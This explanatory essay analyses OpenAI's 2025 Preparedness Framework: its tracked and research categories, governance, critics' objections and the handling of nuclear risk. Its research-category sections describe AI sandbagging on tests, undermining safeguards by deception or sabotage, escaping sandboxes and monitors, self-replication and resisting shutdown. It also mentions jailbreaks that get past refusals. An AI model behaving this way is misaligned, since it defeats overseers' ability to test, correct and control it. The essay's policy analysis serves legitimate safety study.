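# Research categories in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework

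## The Preparedness Framework before and after April 2025

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI published a beta version on 18 December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The beta had four categories of risk, each with thresholds that could stop a release. The 2025 version keeps binding thresholds for three "Tracked Categories". It also lists five "Research Categories", which OpenAI says it will study but sets no thresholds for: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risk. Some of these risks had binding thresholds in the beta.

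The policy covers only very large harms. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used the term "catastrophic risk" and the same threshold for economic damage, but referred only to severe harm to or the death of "many individuals", without giving a number. OpenAI handles lesser harms, such as bias in its products, under other policies.

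### Who decides

Evidence about a new model goes first to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI. SAG works from two internal documents. The Capabilities Report records how the model did on tests in the Tracked Categories. The Safeguards Report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm once deployed, the measures against each, and the risk that remains. SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards.

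The power to decide belongs not to SAG but to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept any remaining risk and can act without SAG's participation. It also appoints SAG's chair, and appoints SAG's members for one-year terms. In 2023 OpenAI promised to consult its board of directors on these appointments, but the 2025 text omits that promise.

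The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse those decisions. When OpenAI restructured itself in October 2025 as a nonprofit controlling a for-profit public benefit corporation, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee would stay with the nonprofit. The committee would also have the power to halt a release even where the risk thresholds allowed it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

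It is unclear whether any of these bodies would stop a determined chief executive. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed outside comparison of the two versions, advised readers to assume that OpenAI does whatever its leadership wants. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. The committee does use its powers, then, but the public doesn't know when or why it used them, so it is hard to tell whether it has ever overruled leadership on something leadership badly wanted.

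### The 2023 framework

OpenAI tracked four categories in 2023: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy and sustain itself and to do AI research. A model could rate low, medium, high or critical in each category.

The cybersecurity category shows how the four risk levels worked. A low-rated model helped attackers only with minor tasks such as translation. A medium-rated model made skilled operators markedly faster at key tasks, and the suggested threshold was saving them more than half their time. A high-rated model could, with the right tools, find flaws in well-defended targets and demonstrate attacks on them without human intervention. A critical-rated model could do this for flaws of every severity, across all software projects.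 OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

Each category got two ratings on a scorecard. The rating before mitigation described the worst case, a model without safeguards and, where useful, with extra training for the misuse in question. OpenAI planned to run the same tests with safeguards in place for the rating after mitigation. In a made-up sample scorecard, a model was rated medium for autonomy before mitigation because it could buy server space with enough help, and low after mitigation because it failed to do so.

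Three "safety baselines" turned the ratings into rules, and a bad rating in any one category was enough to trigger them:

- OpenAI could deploy only models that rated medium or below after mitigation.
- It could develop further only models that rated high or below after mitigation.
- Once a model rated high before mitigation, OpenAI had to have security strong enough to keep anyone from stealing the model and so escaping its controls.

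A forecast of risk could also halt training. OpenAI described a hypothetical case in which its staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. SAG and the chief executive agree, and training stops until mitigations can hold the risk at high and an outside audit confirms the result.

Under the deployment rule, OpenAI could release a model that rated high on raw capability if safeguards brought the rating down, and it noted that limiting access to trusted parties might be enough. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, summarised the rule as a refusal to release anything above "medium risk", which is right only if "risk" means the risk left after mitigation.

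The weak point was how OpenAI measured that second rating. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse the test questions, so it will look harmless. But a user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, can still use the model's full capability. OpenAI described the method as flawed when it dropped it in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the method totally inadequate and the structure that replaced it more sensible.

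### The 2025 framework

The new version assesses a model's capabilities separately from the adequacy of its safeguards, which the scorecard had combined. Its two thresholds, High and Critical, now apply only to capabilities. A model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if they open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must secure the model during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, and it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

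The three Tracked Categories each have their own version of these thresholds.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and Chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
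| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months running |

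The 2025 update lowered some thresholds and raised others. Critical in cybersecurity used to require attacks across all software projects and now requires them only in many critical systems, so a model reaches that level sooner. In biology, a model that helped an expert devise any new threat, even a weak one, would have rated High in 2023. Such help now counts only when the threat is highly dangerous, and the model is then rated Critical.

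OpenAI applies the policy to every frontier model it plans to release. The policy also covers agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) that are substantially more capable than earlier systems, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. OpenAI may review an existing model again if the way people can use it changes, such as when OpenAI publishes its weights (the numbers that make the model work).

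To earn a place among the Tracked Categories, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar policy by Meta. The examples here mostly follow OpenAI's own threat models:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm. A model might coach someone with basic training through making a known pathogen.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for harm. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release.
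- Severe: the harm could reach the scale in the definition. A new pathogen as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones could kill millions.
- Net new: nobody could have produced the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator. A state laboratory making a known weapon would fail this test, while a novice making one would pass.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or no feasible measure can undo it. OpenAI's worry about self-improvement is of this sort, since AI research could speed up until oversight no longer keeps pace.

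A capability that does not meet the criteria for a Tracked Category may still become a Research Category if it could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI includes some capabilities because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others because they could defeat the safeguards on which the Tracked Categories depend, even though they cause no direct harm.

OpenAI chose five research categories. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Sandbagging is performing differently in safety or capability tests than in real use, which makes the tests misleading. Undermining safeguards covers deception, sabotage and other ways for a model to work against the controls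 placed on it. The nuclear and radiological category covers help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

| Category in 2023 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked: Cybersecurity |
| CBRN, biological and chemical part | Tracked: Biological and Chemical |
| CBRN, nuclear and radiological part | Research: Nuclear and Radiological |
| Model autonomy | Tracked: AI Self-improvement. Research: Long-range Autonomy; Autonomous Replication and Adaptation |
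| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| No category of its own | Research: Sandbagging; Undermining Safeguards |

Nuclear risk and replication moved down to the new tier from categories with levels that could block a release. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards had no category in 2023, although OpenAI did plan some tests for deception, so their inclusion in the new tier was closer to a step up.

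Under the measurability criterion, a risk can be plausible and severe and still land in the lower tier because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI was no surer of its measurements in 2023, but it set thresholds anyway and called them speculative. A threshold gives false comfort if no test can detect when a model crosses it, but waiting for good tests leaves the least understood dangers with the weakest constraints.

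### OpenAI's reasons, and what critics made of them

OpenAI announced the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which presents it as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The framework itself lists four developments behind the revision, the most important of which concerns safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its models had until then been too weak to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. It expected that to change soon, and said that building reliable safeguards would take far more planning than measuring capabilities had.

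Another reason for the update was that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often and with less new training. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check that those tests measured the right things. OpenAI also cited the growing number of companies building frontier models, which made it more important to share its methods, and the experience that it and others had gained from running similar policies.

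OpenAI separately justified abolishing the lower two levels, "low" and "medium", by saying that they had played no operational part in its work. No rule in the 2023 framework depended on the difference between them. Every duty began at high or critical, and the requirement that a model be rated "medium or below" for deployment simply meant that it had to be below high. Abolishing the two levels did, however, remove an early warning. In 2023 OpenAI had argued that grading risks would help it get ahead of them, and outsiders could have seen from a published move from low to medium that a model was getting closer to the high threshold.

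The loss of a fixed target matters more. Under the old rule, a model with safeguards had to score medium or below. Now SAG judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI nowhere states how much assurance would suffice. That objection seems right. The new approach describes how safeguards work more accurately, but it also makes violations by OpenAI harder to detect.

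Other promises became conditional. In 2023 OpenAI said that independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations. In 2025 it committed to outside evaluation only where it judges that a deployment warrants it and the testing is feasible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose) and said it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn reported that he was nonetheless glad to see the document updated. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had ignored both the audit and fine-tuning pledges while they were in force, which would make the weaker wording more honest.

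A new provision about competitors drew the sharpest attacks. If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The conditions do limit OpenAI, but OpenAI itself decides whether most of them are met.

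The 2025 text has stayed in force. In May 2026, OpenAI still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and Not For Private Gain found it unchanged in September. By then, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. It had also designated a model called Astra as its first to reach Critical, in the cybersecurity category, in *Path to Astra*.

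## What OpenAI must do for a research category

Section 2.3 of the 2025 framework contains nearly everything OpenAI promises to do about its five research categories. It is little more than a page long and consists of three steps, two sentences about review, and a table of possible responses.

OpenAI has no obligation to put a dangerous capability in this tier. When it finds that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI says only that it "may decide to monitor it" as a Tracked Category or a Research Category. It commits more firmly on the capabilities it has already chosen, saying it "will take" the three steps for them, working both internally and with outside experts.

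### The three steps

For a research category, OpenAI promises to keep developing its threat models. A threat model describes how a capability could lead to severe harm, including who would use it, what the AI would do for them, and which obstacle it would remove. In the Tracked Categories, SAG has to approve every threat model, and OpenAI has to derive thresholds from it. In a research category, any progress on the threat models fulfills the promise, and nobody has to approve it. The work still matters, because immature threat models are OpenAI's stated reason for keeping long-range autonomy and autonomous replication out of the Tracked Categories.

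OpenAI also promises to advance the science of measurement and to invest "towards the development of rigorous evaluations". It has to put effort into building tests, alone or with partners, but the framework doesn't require it to finish one or to run a finished test on its next model.

In a research category, no test score triggers a closer look at a model. For the Tracked Categories, OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. It aims for these tests to rarely miss a dangerous capability or raise a false alarm.

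Finally, OpenAI will share summaries of its findings with the public "where feasible". It decides what is feasible, how much to include in a summary and when to publish it. Some of this latitude is reasonable, because research on nuclear weapons can touch on classified information, and a detailed account of how a model got past a monitor could help someone do the same. But outsiders need this step more than the other two, because without it they can't tell whether OpenAI is doing any of the work. The change log at the back of the framework lists the promises about threat models and measurement as things "we commit to" but omits the promise to share findings. The omission may well be an accident of summarising, since the main text uses "will" for all three.

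In the announcement that accompanied the framework, OpenAI made a broader promise to continue publishing its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier model release. It did not specify whether those findings include the research categories, and the releases it cited as precedents all came before that tier existed.

The framework sets no deadline, budget or minimum amount of work for any of the steps. Leadership is responsible for resourcing the framework, so the chief executive decides how much research happens. OpenAI could arguably comply by assigning one researcher to each category and occasionally publishing a paragraph.

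### Review by SAG

OpenAI will "periodically" review the latest research in each category. SAG receives the results and judges whether there is enough evidence to recommend changing OpenAI's internal practices or the framework. Any recommendation goes to leadership, which can reject it.

"Periodically" sets no fixed interval, so reviews could be a month or three years apart. For the Tracked Categories, OpenAI also promises a review whenever it learns "significant new information". It makes no such promise for the research categories, so even a significant result on self-copying would not by itself oblige anyone to act before the next review. Two general provisions that also cover research categories partly fill this gap. OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least once a year, and it can ask SAG to process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops quickly.

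The burden of proof also differs between the two tiers. SAG must be confident that the safeguards are good enough before it recommends deploying a High model, so doubt counts against release. In a research category, SAG needs sufficient evidence to recommend a change, so doubt leaves everything as it is. The rule therefore favours doing nothing new about some of these risks, which are in the tier precisely because nobody can measure them well and are normally in doubt.

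### Why a capability belongs in the lower tier

OpenAI gives two grounds for research status: a lack of rigorous measurement and an indirect threat to the safeguards of the Tracked Categories. It doesn't say which ground applies to each category, but its definitions and explanations make this easy to tell for most of them.

Nuclear and radiological risk is hard to measure because, according to OpenAI, nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Autonomous replication and adaptation is also hard to measure. OpenAI defines it as a capability that amounts to severe harm independently of the Tracked Categories, and says that the threat model for it is not yet mature.

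Undermining safeguards is the clearest case of the indirect kind. If a model disables a monitor, the harm comes from the cyberattack that the monitor would have caught. Sandbagging, in which a model does badly on tests on purpose, is similar, but it distorts the tests that determine whether a model needs safeguards. If a model's scores stay below the indicative thresholds, SAG may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. A sandbagging model could therefore avoid every later check. OpenAI tries to draw out a model's full ability by using the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses, but these measures would not necessarily expose a model that was doing badly on purpose.

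Long-range autonomy fits both descriptions. OpenAI says it put the category in this tier because the threat model is immature. But in the cybersecurity entry, OpenAI warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed test environments) and monitoring, and so compromise its ability to track "all other risks".

Better tests and threat models could move nuclear risk or replication up to the Tracked Categories. Sandbagging could fail OpenAI's criteria for tracking indefinitely, because better tests would not make it directly harmful. A capability like sandbagging can affect a release only through the rules for the Tracked Categories, by changing how OpenAI tests a model for dangerous skills or protects against them.

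It is also much harder to set a threshold for these indirect risks than for whether a model can write a working exploit. OpenAI defines both sandbagging and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", whereas the tracked thresholds concern only what a model can do. A propensity is a tendency, and it can vary with the situation, including whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

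### The "potential responses"

The version below condenses each entry in the "Potential response" column of the table in section 2.3 and adds the reason that best explains why the category is in the tier.

| Research Category | Main ground | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Both | Require a misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
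| Sandbagging | Weakens safeguards | Test in a way that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Hard to measure | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Weakens safeguards | Require safeguards that withstand it if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Hard to measure | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

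Two of these responses contain the word "require", although the column heading describes them as potential. "Potential" may mean only that the capability might never appear, and that the requirements would bind OpenAI if it did. Alternatively, the column may be a set of options, and OpenAI may choose a different response or none.

The table's wording suggests that the responses it lists for research categories are binding. Two rows apply when a model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, and they use the same verb, "require", as the binding rules for those categories. Other parts of the framework suggest that the responses are optional. They are not among the steps that OpenAI says it "will take". The body of the framework repeats the main duties for High and Critical models, saying that such models "must" have safeguards before deployment, but it has no similar sentence about the responses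 for research categories. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI also postpones decisions about governance until the category "matures". On balance the responses look optional, but a reader who sees "require" next to a trigger that a model has met could reasonably expect OpenAI to comply. This ambiguity later became central to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Of the responses, making replication a Tracked Category would change the most, because it would bring thresholds and a possible halt to development. But the row doesn't specify what finding would lead to this, and OpenAI would still have to decide that replication meets its criteria. The sandbagging response would change less and is easier to use. If a model solves few tasks on a hacking test and the testers find signs that it was holding back, they can look for a method that gets its full performance, or they can rate it on a cautious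 estimate of what it would have scored. The second option is useful only if the estimate is high enough to cover the shortfall, and the testers don't know how large that is.

Results from the research categories already have one use in the upper tier. To show that a misaligned model (one that causes harm on its own, without a malicious user) could not do severe harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims:

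- The model is not capable of acting autonomously.
- It applies human values reliably, with few signs of deception or scheming.
- It follows instructions, and the instructions rule out severe harm.
- Human and AI oversight catches harmful actions.
- The system is built so that the model cannot take harmful actions, for example because it lacks the necessary permissions.

OpenAI gives tests of long-range autonomy as its example of evidence for the first claim. Evidence of undermining safeguards would bear on the second and fourth. Research Categories can therefore affect deployment decisions, but only to a limited extent, because at the High level OpenAI's rules for the Tracked Categories require misalignment safeguards only for cybersecurity, and only before large-scale internal use. The rules require security controls and protection against misuse for models that are High in biology, and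 only security controls for models that are High in self-improvement.

### The two tiers compared

The difference between the tiers is easiest to see one duty at a time.

| Duty | Tracked Category | Research Category |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical, derived from a threat model that SAG approves | None |
| Testing at each covered deployment | Automated tests on every covered model | None required |
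| Capabilities Report | Test results go to SAG before deployment | None required |
| Safeguards Report | Sets out the protections for a model that reaches a threshold | Potential extra demands in two categories, if the model is already High or Critical elsewhere |
| Published results | Results in every category for major deployments, plus the safeguards for a High model | Summaries "where feasible" |
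| Outside testing | If OpenAI thinks it is warranted and it is feasible | None required; OpenAI works with outside experts on research |
| Security against theft of the model | Set controls for a High model | None specific to the category |
| Bar on deployment | Applies to a High model until its safeguards are sufficient | None |
| Halt to development | Applies to a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None |

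Most of these gaps follow from the first row. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but research categories have no thresholds, so the promise can't apply to them. The framework also covers deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, so progress in a research category alone would not bring a model under it. OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier release anyway, so this gap is more likely to matter for a small update or a model that OpenAI keeps internal.

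The reports to SAG can include slightly more about research categories than the table suggests. A Capabilities Report should include any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret the test results, and signs of sandbagging would clearly affect that. OpenAI also promises to publish any context about a model's capabilities that was "decisive" in the decision to deploy. A finding about a research category could qualify, but OpenAI determines what was decisive, and it would not have to publish a finding that leadership considered and set aside.

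The framework's requirements for outside testing are weak in both tiers, but OpenAI has since gone beyond them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, as well as its safeguards and monitoring. Much of this work falls within the subject of the research categories. The 2025 framework doesn't require this arrangement or prevent OpenAI from ending it.

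Tracked and research categories differ most sharply in whether the framework can require OpenAI to stop work. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. If the tests had instead shown that Astra could copy itself and acquire money and computers without help from its hacking skills, section 2.3 would have required OpenAI to continue its research and give SAG the results at the next review. Leadership could still have stopped the work, but no rule would have required it to.

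### Criticisms of the tier

The harshest academic criticism, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), applies to the whole framework. It uses affordance theory, which studies how objects make actions easier or harder for particular people. The theory distinguishes between objects that request an action and objects that demand it. For example, a car requests that the driver fasten the seat belt if it beeps until the belt is fastened, and demands it if it will not start until then.

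One analysis compared the framework with an MIT repository that sorts AI risks into 24 groups. It found that the framework requests some evaluation for three groups and some research for another three. For the other 18, OpenAI may evaluate the risk but is not asked to. One of the three research groups is competition between developers, which is not among OpenAI's five research categories. The other two cover models that pursue their own goals and models that lack capability or robustness. The analysis concluded that the framework requests research on "rogue" AI and on nuclear and radiological weapons, without systematic evaluation or guidelines for safeguards.

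On the scale used by Coggins and colleagues, nothing in either tier amounts to a demand, because the framework is only a document and the chief executive can bypass it. They are right, but no voluntary policy could count as a demand by that standard, and it obscures a difference between the tiers that turned out to matter. OpenAI slowed work on Astra when a Tracked Category called for it, which suggests that a "request" with a threshold attached can have real effects. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation, which can give a company's written promises more force than they have on paper. Despite these objections, their narrower finding that a request for research asks less of OpenAI than a request for evaluation still holds.

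Other critics accept that OpenAI means what it writes but object to what it left out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should at least have defined High and Critical levels for the research categories, even without a way to measure them. He argued that the risks remain while research continues, so OpenAI should make a qualitative judgement in the meantime and treat a model as High if it suspects that the model might be. He could accept the lower status of nuclear risk, but thought that autonomy was advancing too quickly for OpenAI to demote it. Coggins and colleagues similarly criticise the measurability criterion because a capability can cause severe harm even if nobody can measure it.

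The best reply is that an unmeasured threshold could give false comfort. It doesn't constrain anyone, because a company in a hurry will conclude that its model hasn't crossed it.

This reply is right about a rule that waits for proof of danger. It is less convincing against Mowshowitz's proposal, under which suspicion is enough. OpenAI has in effect followed that principle itself. It restricted Astra in August 2026 when it could not rule out a Critical capability, weeks before it concluded that the model had one. But OpenAI had years of work on cybersecurity tests behind that judgement. Without any tests for replication, it could never rule that capability out, and a strict version of the rule might stop every new model. A workable threshold therefore needs at least crude tests and a wide margin for error. That is a far lower bar than the "rigorous" measurement OpenAI wants before it tracks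 a category, and OpenAI might have been able to meet it for some of the five categories.

The writer who compared the two versions in detail welcomed the research categories as an improvement, but doubted that OpenAI had a real plan for models that undermine safeguards, or would necessarily notice such a model. The writer also pointed out that OpenAI's promise to publish test results covers only the Tracked Categories, so it leaves out long-range autonomy, which may determine whether a model needs misalignment safeguards.

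Both doubts are reasonable, but for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, a promise of research is more than OpenAI had offered before. The 2023 framework had no separate entry for either and dealt with misalignment in little more than a sentence. It required dependable evidence that a model with critical capabilities would not begin a critical-risk task unless explicitly told to. Now that the framework names both categories, outsiders can ask OpenAI what it has found about each.

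In 2023 OpenAI had a dedicated workstream for finding new kinds of risk as they emerged, which it called "unknown unknowns". The 2025 text drops both the term and the workstream. Mowshowitz considers this a serious loss because a list of named dangers protects only against dangers somebody has already thought of. The detailed comparison welcomes the change, arguing that the idea never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. OpenAI can still add categories through its general risk assessment, so the loss is perhaps smaller than Mowshowitz suggests. Even so, a team assigned to look for unfamiliar risks is more likely to find one than an optional process that anyone may start.

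Mowshowitz's most basic objection is that a model with High capabilities that is undermining its safeguards is dangerous and misaligned, so OpenAI should not be looking for safeguards strong enough to release it anyway. He considers such controls reasonable as a second line of defence but reckless as the main plan.

OpenAI's response is sensible for a model that is only able to defeat its safeguards, since any sufficiently skilled model will have that ability to some degree and safeguards ought to withstand it. The objection is hard to answer when the model also tends to use the ability, because the row doesn't require OpenAI to retrain the model or hold it back. In August 2026 OpenAI moved towards Mowshowitz's position. It began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)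 on hold while it gathered more of that evidence. It described this as part of an approach that would extend beyond the existing framework.

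## Nuclear and radiological risk

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release a model that gave too much help with nuclear or radiological weapons. In 2025 it moved both risks to the research tier, where no such limit applies, but continued to track biological and chemical weapons. A nuclear weapon explodes through a nuclear chain reaction, while a radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", only spreads radioactive material. OpenAI's reasons for the move fit nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones.

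### The thresholds of 2023

OpenAI wrote one set of levels for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, so the same definitions had to cover both a virus and an atomic bomb.

| Level in 2023 | What the model could do | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Improve existing experts' ability to create a known threat | Nothing that would stop a release |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | Tighten security, and hold back release until safeguards brought the rating down to medium |
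| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, enable anyone at all to create a known one, or complete the engineering or synthesis without human intervention | Hold back further development until safeguards brought the rating down to high |

A model would have been rated High if, for example, it enabled someone who had taken an introductory physics course to make a radiological device, and Critical if it enabled someone with no training to make one. A model that only helped experienced weapons scientists with a known design would have been rated Medium, and OpenAI could have released it.

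The 2023 text recognised that some of these weapons are harder to make than others. OpenAI wrote that a model able to help people with basic training required "drastic action", especially in biology and chemistry, because the material requirements there were "not as onerous". So OpenAI knew about the physical barriers to a nuclear weapon when it set the thresholds. Its sample scorecard also sketched a test in which nuclear and radiological specialists and students, as well as biologists, tried to write instructions for making a weapon, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model.

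### The definition of 2025

Under the new definition, a model has the radiological capability if it can "meaningfully counterfactually enable" the creation of a radiological threat, which means that whoever created the threat could not have done so without the model. It has the nuclear capability if it makes it possible, or significantly faster, for someone to develop or gain "access to" a nuclear threat without being detected.

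This definition is wider than the old High level in that it doesn't depend on the user's expertise. It would include a model that significantly sped up a government's secret weapons programme, even one that used a known design. The old framework would have rated that kind of help Medium. The word "access" also seems to cover help with acquiring a finished weapon. The condition about detection narrows the definition, because a programme that other governments notice would not count. OpenAI doesn't explain this condition, but a plausible reason is that governments can respond to a programme they have discovered.

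If the capability appears, OpenAI might respond by heightening safeguards and considering further actions "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". OpenAI says this must account for the complexity of handling classified information. It doesn't name an agency or say what result would start the consultation.

Consulting the government makes sense, since officials know things about these weapons that OpenAI does not. But OpenAI would first have to notice the capability, which it is not required to test for.

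### What OpenAI tested before the change

OpenAI published little work on nuclear risk in the first months of the old framework. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it focused its CBRN work on biological threats because they were the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. In December, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) included three evaluations of the full o1 model's nuclear and radiological capabilities.

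The most informative of these used nine specialists with experience in industry and government, found by a senior member of OpenAI's national security team. They learned the framework's risk levels, passed a 20-question quiz on them, and then talked with a version of o1 that had no training to refuse dangerous requests. They had to find out whether the model could help someone create a weapon and rate each conversation from low to critical.

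Of the 42 conversations, 32 received a final rating of low and 10 a final rating of medium. The experts had initially rated four of them high, but other experts reviewed those four and lowered each rating. The released version of o1 refused all the prompts from conversations that had been rated medium or high, and OpenAI gave it an overall rating of low for nuclear and radiological risk.

That rating depended on the refusals. Without them, experts thought almost a quarter of the conversations reached medium, the level at which a model helps people who are already experts. OpenAI sent conversations for a second opinion only if the first rating was high or above, so reviewers could correct ratings that were too high, but nobody routinely checked those that might have been too low.

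Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote the other two evaluations, both multiple-choice tests. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert knowledge, calculation and connecting ideas across fields. Its topics included radiation exposure, the sabotage of nuclear facilities and the illegal acquisition of radioactive material.

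OpenAI reused both tests for deep research, a system that browses the web and writes long reports. It published the results in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), seven weeks before it replaced the framework.

| Evaluation | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with experts | 32 low, 10 medium | Not among the two evaluations listed |
| 222 questions on nuclear engineering | 20% better than GPT-4o, an earlier model | 3% better than o1 |
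| 87 questions requiring expert knowledge | 70% | 74% |

These scores are hard to interpret because OpenAI compared them only with other models' scores. For a comparable biology test, it reported that the median expert scored 57% and that experts working to a consensus scored 80%. Without similar figures for the nuclear tests, a reader can't tell whether 74% is the level of a good student or a weapons engineer. OpenAI also didn't say what score would suggest that a model was close to High. One strength of the tests, as OpenAI pointed out, is that the questions had never appeared online, so deep research could not look up the answers.

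OpenAI concluded that neither system could "meaningfully assist" in developing these weapons. Both times, it cautioned that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in making a weapon. It added that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". In the deep research card, it also cited the physical difficulty of making one of these weapons. Governments tightly control fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), and the plants that produce it are expensive and hard to hide.

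### OpenAI's argument, criterion by criterion

By April 2025, OpenAI was using these caveats to justify moving the category. It wrote that basic information about weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon also takes a great deal of classified knowledge and expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. It concluded that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, because of the resources involved and the legal controls on information and equipment.

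A Tracked Category must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI doesn't say which of them nuclear risk fails. The answers below are inferences from its arguments and definitions, with separate answers for radiological weapons.

| Criterion | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, at least for a state or group able to get fissile material | Yes |
| Measurable | Doubtful without government help | Probably, at least in large part |
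| Severe | Yes | Doubtful for deaths, possible for economic damage |
| Net new | Yes, if the model helps someone who could not have built a weapon before | Doubtful, and dependent on the attacker |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes, in most attacks that would be severe enough |

Nuclear risk clearly meets the severity and speed criteria, since one explosion in a city could kill far more people than the thousands in OpenAI's definition. Whether it is "net new" depends on who is building the weapon. A state that already has nuclear weapons doesn't need a model's help to make another. But if a model enabled a terrorist group to build one, or a new state to build one much faster and in secret, the risk would be net new because the tools of 2021 could not have produced that outcome.

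The physical barriers are mainly relevant to the plausibility criterion. They give strong reason to doubt that a small group with a chatbot could build a bomb, because even good advice can't supply plutonium. They matter less for a government that already has a nuclear industry and lacks only know-how, and the 2025 definition doesn't exclude governments. The criterion also requires only an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm, and such a path exists even if few people could follow it.

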